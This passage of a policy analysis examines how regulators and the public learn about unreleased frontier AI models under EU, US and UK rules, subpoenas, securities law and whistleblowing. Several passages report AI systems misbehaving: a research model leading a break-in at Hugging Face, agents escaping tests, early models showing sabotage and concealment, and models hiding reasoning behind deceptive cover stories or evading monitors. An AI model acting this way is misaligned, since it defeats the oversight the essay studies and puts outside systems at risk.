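Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A model that writes most of the code in a company's products, as Claude does at Anthropic, is probably essential to them, while one that summarises staff meetings is not. The hardest case, and the most important for safety, is a model that runs experiments to help build its successor. The company could argue that no particular unreleased model is essential because its researchers would manage with an older one. That argument seems unconvincing for a company that already hands most of its coding to AI, and it will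 become less convincing as companies rely more on their newest models. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A company could also try to claim that all its internal use is research. The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption protects work such as training a model to misbehave so that safety researchers can study it, but that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify. Testing a model before any internal deployment is arguably also outside the Act.

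### Internal versions of a public model

The European Commission defines a "model" broadly, which narrows the gap. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the company later develops from that run counts as the same model. If a company sells a filtered version and keeps a helpful-only version for its researchers, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers both. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, would also count as one model.

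The uncertain cases are models from a separate pretraining run that the company never sells. The research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face may be one of them. If OpenAI developed it from the same run as a public model, the two count as one model under the AI Act. If not, officials would have to rely on the arguments about internal systems.

The Commission can also learn about some models before they exist. A company must estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the company must notify the Commission of the figure within two weeks. None of the reviews or state laws described so far gives outsiders such early notice. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes this duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that always meant to keep a model internal could therefore argue that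 it had nothing to notify, although one that planned to sell the model and then changed its mind would already have disclosed it.

### What companies send to the AI Office

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, requires three main kinds of document from the companies that have signed it.

The safety framework describes in general terms how a company assesses and reduces risk across the models it develops, sells or uses. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. This estimate gives officials some information about unreleased models without naming any of them.

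The model report is much more detailed. A company must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, give all the relevant test results, and attach at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Under Measure 7.1, the company also describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues object that the measure doesn't specify what this description should contain. One company could write "coding assistance" and another could explain which parts of its training pipeline the model may change, and both could claim to have complied.

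The company must also outline in its model report how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ in capabilities. It must report material changes in the risk landscape, for example by summarising a new architecture that makes training much more efficient. Anthropic removed this kind of information from METR's public report because competitors could use it. The AI Office gets the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

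The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the company is acting in good faith, it may send a shorter interim version and finish the full report within 15 business days. These deadlines depend on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and published its system card on 7 April. If staff use in the EU had counted, an interim report would have been due in February and the full one by 17 March, three weeks before the card.

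Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

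The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike California's SB 53, the Code requires a report on stolen weights even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so under the five-day limit its first report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI did notify the EU. Kwon and Casper expect the duty to report incidents to apply even to models a company never releases, but a company could still dispute whether the Act covers such a model.

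### Outside evaluators and what the public can read

The Code gives outside evaluators stronger rights than METR had at Anthropic, though mainly for models already on the market. A signatory must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The public often never gets that last version, so evaluators could examine at least some unreleased variants. The company's disclosure rules must not let it delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A model is exempt if it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

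The chapter also defines "independent" strictly. An evaluator may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. METR might not meet this definition because it receives free tokens.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The chapter doesn't require companies to publish incident reports.

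| Document | Does the AI Office get it for a model that only staff use? | What the company has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, if the company has signed, but only as a general description | A summary, where necessary |
| Model report | Only if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | A summary, where necessary |
| Serious incident report | Probably, if the model is within the Act | Nothing |

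Companies submit these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Officials must then protect trade secrets and public security. These protections make it easier for companies to be candid, but readers outside the AI Office can't tell whether a short public summary reflects a thorough report or a poor one.

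### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters most for unreleased models. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act. The European Commission expects companies that don't follow the Code to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These companies may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how the companies work.

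Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, ask a company to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A recall would achieve little for a model that was never on the market. If the Act covers such a model, the power to evaluate it is the most useful of these for checking the company's claims about it.

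Officials also need the expertise to use these powers. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. This is a serious weakness because the office has to judge models it can't read about anywhere else.

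### How internal models can escape the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that all four share in some form.

Companies and officials may disagree about whether internal use triggers a duty. California and New York require a risk review before a company uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines the phrase. It is unclear whether it covers a model that ten engineers each use for an hour a day, or a single copy of a model that runs unattended on the training cluster for a month. The federal proposal defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model without complying does not apply to a model used only internally.

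Lawmakers could base the duties on what a model does, such as performing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive infrastructure. This would target the danger well, but officials would depend on the company's description of the work. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one that they use briefly. In the EU, the Commission could reduce the uncertainty more easily by adding an example to its guidelines in which work on the training pipeline for commercial models counts as essential. It has already promised to review the guidelines as technology changes, but a company could still challenge the new example in court.

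Another gap is that internal models keep changing after a company has assessed them. If weekly retraining raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by two percentage points each time, and the company reports only week-to-week changes of five points or more, the rate would rise 20 points in ten weeks without a report. The Code does better than a fixed schedule because new tools or extra computing power can require an updated report. But the company decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument. Kwon and Casper suggest reassessing a model when it shows particular abilities, takes on new high-stakes work or is involved in worrying incidents. They also suggest continuous records that officials can inspect. Companies might then train models to pass the tests, and governments would need people who can interpret the records. A simpler improvement would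 be to compare each version with the last one the company reported, which would catch the increase in this example by the third week.

Officials also can't ask for documents about a model they don't know exists. New York will learn from its registration requirement which companies to watch, but not which models they are running. If a European company never notified the Commission of an internal model, the AI Office could have the power to inspect it but no reason to try. Kwon and Casper propose fuller confidential reports that include test data and methods. Governments would need secure systems and expert staff to handle these reports, as they already have for banks, nuclear plants and drug companies.

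Their reading of the EU rules seems somewhat inconsistent. They argue that most internal models would count as placed on the market once a company builds them into working systems, but also that the AI Office would mainly receive the general safety framework for such models. If the first point is right, the AI Office should also receive the detailed model report.

None of these remedies works without credible penalties. Kwon and Casper list fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing products until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal model can do. Officials would still have to discover violations, and if a model never leaves the company, employees may be the only people who can report them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel where AI whistleblowers could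 report anonymously, because they considered existing legal protection too limited.

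## Government testing in the United States and Britain

The United States once had a reporting duty that did not depend on release. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. The duty covered current and planned training runs above 10^26 computing operations, a threshold California later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which left only voluntary arrangements. Fifteen companies had made safety commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute test their models before release.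 That institute is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews too, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

### Thirty days before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes its structure as close to that of the Biden requirement he had revoked. For models that stay inside a company, the differences matter more than the similarities, because Biden's requirement began with training, while Trump's framework is voluntary and sets its timing by counting back from a model's release.

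The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking (secret tests of what their models can do). A developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The law firm Pillsbury says this access comes with protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and against insider risks.

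Counting back from release to partners is better than counting back from general release, because partners may get a model long before the public does. Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced it for partners on 7 April. If the order had applied then, the 30-day window would have opened on 8 March, twelve days after staff began using the model. A model that never goes to partners has no release date to count back from, so under this framework officials would see it only if the developer chose to tell them about it.

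The order is also mainly about hacking. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) points to models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex cyber operations with little human help. By testing for these skills, officials could learn a lot about what a stolen or misused model could do, but much less about whether a model deceives its overseers or how much of its developer's research it is doing.

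### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Trump's order says that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not have created one, because it invokes no statute that would support it. But the government had other powers, and on 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, presumably because a service open to the public can't easily check every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July.

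Outside researchers therefore lost access for 19 days to the public model they had used to check many of Anthropic's claims about the restricted one. Government action can reverse a model's release, leaving outsiders with less evidence.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want government vetting of this kind to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best route to a wider launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

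Critics with different politics have called this de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress makes the case from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar one from the right in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president decides who may release what, under rules nobody else can read. RANE, a risk analysis firm, worries that such limits will slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

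The motive is also disputed. One commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that security fears were not the main reason, and that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of Claude. The Foundation for American Innovation's account treats the security fears as genuine. Test results might settle the dispute, but none are public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't show that OpenAI got better treatment, and OpenAI also had to limit a launch. But favouritism is hard to rule out because officials keep their criteria secret.

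The system may also give companies a reason to keep models internal for longer. Releasing a model can lead to a request to delay or an export order, but using it inside the company to write code and run experiments does not, at least under the terms known to outsiders.

### What officials see and what they publish

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators have written to the administration for information. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration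 was still refusing to release any.

| | What officials have | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | The NSA director's decision | No published threshold |
| The model before release | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | Nothing until someone announces or leaks it |
| Results of classified tests | The results, which they may share with developers and researchers | Whatever officials or the developer choose to release |
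| The framework's rules | The final text | Press reports and the June order |
| A request to limit a release | The request and the reasons for it | For GPT-5.6, leaks and then OpenAI's own statement |

CAISI publishes some of its work. In autumn 2025 it released a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. Anyone could download those models and repeat the tests. The government publishes much less about its tests of unreleased American models, which nobody else can repeat.

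Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that had seen the tests could train a model to pass them, and a detailed report on how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers. Neither concern applies to the rules of the framework. The government could publish who qualifies, how long a review takes and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing any test questions. After each review, it could also release a short notice giving the dates, the areas tested and, if the company has announced the model, its name.

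### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, for which Elon Musk signed. The two-page text has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

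- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. He said companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

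It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Participants there repeated the government's assurance about the recent cryptography findings. Under the schedule they agreed, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls that keep models out of systems they should not access, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

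Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and meet the hiring deadline with no audit under way.

The most promising words in the accord for unreleased models are "during training", because controls that apply then should cover a model whether or not the company later releases it. But the reported terms don't specify whether "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff, or whether the auditor must examine a model before staff start using it. They also don't specify whether the auditor gets to use the model or only reads about the controls. A company could argue that it had complied by showing its auditor only the monitoring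 system for its public models.

The terms also leave publication to the companies. The auditor reports to the board, and no reported term gives the government or the public a right to the findings. Outsiders might learn only that an auditor exists, whereas METR, in its work at Anthropic, could at least disclose that the company had removed most of its best evidence. The simplest improvement would be for each company to publish the auditor's name, the models and period covered, and a conclusion in the auditor's own words.

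The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the 120 days began in early October, the report is due around the beginning of February, just after the deadline for minimum standards. The report would be a natural place to define internal deployment and decide who sees the audits.

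### A proposal on AI that builds AI

Officials would not learn from either the June order or the accord how fast AI is taking over AI research. To fill this gap, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving Washington a closer look at this work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

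The proposed duty would suit unreleased models well because it concerns work inside the company rather than a launch. It would also produce evidence from more than one developer. METR's report, which appeared ten days after the proposal became public, covered only Anthropic, which had volunteered. Officials had no comparable study of whether OpenAI or Google was speeding up at a similar rate.

It is hard to choose what to measure. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's records, could offer only a subjective judgement of how much of the acceleration was due to AI. A company filling in a form would do no better, and it would have an interest in the answer. It seems wiser to make companies report things they can count, such as the share of changes to training code that no person reviews. This is close to one of the four questions Charnock and colleagues would ask first. Evaluators could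 then argue about causes using the same kinds of figures for every company.

Such reports would need some confidentiality, though Anthropic's worry about helping competitors applies less to a report to a government agency than to publication. Legislators could also require public summaries, perhaps with ranges instead of exact figures, because otherwise the proposal would inform only officials.

### How Britain's institute gets access

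The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Developers give it access voluntarily and can stop at any time. Early access also helps the British government defend itself. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems.

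Unlike its American counterpart, AISI has published results on a restricted model while the public still could not use it. In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI released its own evaluation of the model's hacking skills. The hardest test the model passed was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

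AISI also said the result might overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

Anthropic's system card attributes a similar result to unnamed partners. The AISI report is more useful because readers know who ran the test, how often the model succeeded and what the test lacked. AISI does not sell AI models, but it depended on Anthropic for access to this one, and readers cannot repeat the test. The evaluation covered only hacking, and outsiders got no comparable government report on the sabotage or concealment that Anthropic had seen in early versions of the model.

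### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it to selected organisations in September 2026. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Early reports described this as the company's choice. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) said that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, and that some in Britain feared Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier AI.

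A different explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) collects the two sides' statements. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. It had written in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

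These accounts fit together fairly well. Anthropic withheld the model, probably because the White House wanted it to. The request was not an order, but refusing would have been risky, because three months earlier the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. The official's reference to a standing policy is harder to accept, because if the policy already applied to every new model, it doesn't explain why Mythos 5.1 was the first one from Anthropic that AISI missed. Perhaps American testers had finished testing earlier models soon enough for the British to test them before release. Outsiders can't check this, because the framework is secret.

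The American argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws in widely used software is dangerous to share before those flaws are fixed, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. But a second government can catch what the first one misses, and it has less reason to play down the faults of American products. Delaying AISI also harms the public more than it harms British officials, because AISI publishes some of its findings on restricted models. If only the US government tests a model, the public may get no findings at all.

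The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said he was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said people who rely on someone else's technology "have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model from an American company.

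The European Commission was in a similar position in the spring. On 1 June, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. This was almost eight weeks after the company announced the model and two months before the Commission could use its enforcement powers under the AI Act.

On 3 December, a British minister told the House of Commons that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". The answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), doesn't cover models that companies never deploy externally, and the minister didn't mention that Mythos 5.1 had been an exception. The minister also didn't correct a mistake in the question. David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked about Anthropic's decision "to pause the release" of its next model, but Dario Amodei had announced a delay to pretraining. Members of Parliament can ask for better information,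 as the committee seeking METR's full report has done, but they often start from the same press summaries as everyone else.

### Subpoenas and securities filings

The US government can demand some documents from AI companies under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

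A subpoena is stronger than anything in the accord because a company can't decline it. The FTC's power covers unfair or deceptive practices, but a model used only by staff has no customers who could be deceived. The agency can more easily investigate such a model on the basis of the company's public statements. If a developer advertises strict internal monitoring and its records show that the monitoring missed most test runs, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. It could conceivably treat a broken promise under the accord as deceptive too. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force, so he would know what the companies had promised.

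FTC investigations are normally confidential. The public would learn what was in the documents mainly if the agency brought a case or announced a settlement, perhaps years after the company had replaced the models concerned.

US securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to file a public registration statement describing the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the statement is materially false or leaves out something important. Once listed, the company must keep updating what it has told investors. These requirements can lead a company to describe a risk more bluntly than it otherwise would. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in its listing filing it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

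Investors can infer little from one such sentence. Lawyers list many things that "may" happen, because a warning protects the company if the event occurs and does little harm if it doesn't. The filings also leave out whatever a reasonable investor would not consider important. A dangerous ability in an internal model belongs in a filing if it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or a cancelled product. If it threatened only people outside the company and had no likely effect on the business, securities law would not require the company to mention it.

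The rules require more disclosure about theft. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. This applies to incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into someone else's. But if the weights of a listed developer's best unreleased model were stolen, the developer would probably have to tell investors once it judged the loss material. Under California's SB 53, it would have to tell the state only if the theft led to injury or death.

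## Dismissed researchers and anonymous sources at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees often know about a stolen or misbehaving model well before regulators or investors do. In autumn 2026, some of them became sources on events inside OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, and almost eight weeks later Axios reported the worries of more than two dozen unnamed people.

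### Two accounts of the OpenAI dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which had published its own findings five weeks earlier. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

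OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers objected in public, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not identify the information in any of these statements.

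The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. Their individual accounts differ:

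- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, but they didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
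- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.

Communication with METR therefore can't explain all three dismissals, and may not fully explain Korbak's. OpenAI didn't mention METR in its account to Forlini, but that doesn't amount to denying what Korbak says he was told.

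The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The letter argues that Korbak and Balesni followed the rules as they stood, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". It doesn't deny that they shared material with outsiders. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the three broke "clear policies". If the rules were unsettled, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still done something that OpenAI considered a violation. Outsiders would need to see the policies and a written statement of the reasons for the firings to decide who is right. METR knows what Korbak told it, but may not know what OpenAI had allowed him to say.

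OpenAI has a fair reason to say little, because employers seldom discuss former employees' conduct and the details might reveal the information the company wants to protect. But it could publish rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, as the three ask, without discussing anyone's case. Until it does, a cautious employee has good reason to tell evaluators less.

### What Axios's sources said

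*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies gave Mills short replies, but some of their other public statements are relevant to the same claims.

| What the sources said | What the companies have said | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Both have announced results from unreleased models, but neither reply to Mills compares those models with public ones | How large the gap is |
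| The models are difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests | OpenAI has disclosed agents that escaped from tests | Which models and tests the sources meant, and how often control failed |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" | OpenAI's chief scientist has said that readable reasoning is "trending in a negative direction" | How often this happens, and whether the models are deceiving people |
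| Many employees doubt that the models can be released safely | OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases; Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back | How many employees, and what evidence they have seen |
| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones | Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" | Whether executives are seriously considering either |

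The claim that much stronger models exist has the best support, because the companies have announced results from such models. The claims about control are plausible after the Hugging Face break-in, but without a model's name or a test result, outsiders cannot tell whether the sources were describing a new problem or incidents OpenAI had already disclosed.

Mills also says that Anthropic's mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the Riemann hypothesis proof, a detail missing from the proof's announcement. She doesn't say how she knows. Anthropic had earlier described an unreleased research version that failed to prove the hypothesis, so the two may be the same model, or someone may have confused them.

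More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small part of the workforce. If 30 people had spoken to Mills and the companies employed 10,000 between them, the sources would make up at most 0.3% of the staff, since some worked elsewhere. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Several sources may have heard the same rumour from the same colleague, and then their agreement would be weak evidence. A better sign of wide concern is the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed, though people could sign it without having seen a dangerous model.

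The story's headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which is a stronger claim than the text makes. Some of the insiders Mills interviewed think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell what they produce, which would leave outsiders knowing much less. Even METR relied partly on the public's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 when it judged that the model posed little risk.

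### What employees know that reports leave out

An employee can reveal that a model exists before the company has named it. This helps with the problem Kwon and Casper described, that officials can't ask for documents about a model they have never heard of. The Axios story doesn't name the models, but a committee or regulator could use it to ask each company how many such models it has, how long staff have been using them and which safeguards apply.

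Employees can also reveal disagreement inside a company. A risk report usually presents a single conclusion, and disagreement may disappear while the company prepares it. Anthropic, for example, counted its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 as unanimous only after following up with five of the 16 respondents.

Third, they can report conduct that departs from company policy. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the alert of 27 June, and the decision to let the hacking test continue, two months before the public did. An employee who works on monitoring would know if a company had promised to monitor every training run but left some out. An evaluator could find the omission only by asking for the right records.

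Sometimes an employee reveals something about a model in passing. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues mention that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of "Astra-class models". Readers learn from this that OpenAI had noticed a drop and thought it worth investigating, but not how large the drop was, because the letter gives no measurements.

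### Partial views, motives and silence

Most employees see only part of a company's work. A researcher who watches a model evade one monitor may not know that another would have caught it, and an engineer who sees nothing wrong may never have had access to the most capable model. It is hard to tell from someone's job title what they have seen, and readers of an anonymous account don't even know the title.

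Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Dismissed employees have reputations to defend, and so does the company that dismissed them. Current employees may exaggerate a danger because they want development to slow down. They may also own shares, which could gain value if investors believe the company has an extraordinary unreleased model. These possible motives are a reason to give more weight to details that someone else can confirm, though they don't make an account false.

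Public departures don't always concern unreleased models. The American radio station KFGO summarised one week at OpenAI in early 2026. A researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate users. OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". As with Korbak, outsiders had two incompatible explanations and no access to the evidence. From both cases, the public learned about disputes over products, but very little about what OpenAI's internal models could do.

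Confidentiality agreements can keep people quiet long after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused risked losing their equity. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half the signatories withheld their names.

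People already disagreed then about when a safety discussion becomes a leak. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed that year. Aschenbrenner says the company objected to a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Two years later, Korbak and Balesni were in a similar argument over what they could share and with whom.

### What a worker may report, and to whom

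In California, SB 53 protects employees who report a developer if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

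| Who receives the report | What it may concern | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a safety colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | SB 53, for safety staff |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | The same | SB 53, for safety staff; an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law |
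| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | A possible breach of securities law | Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop the report |
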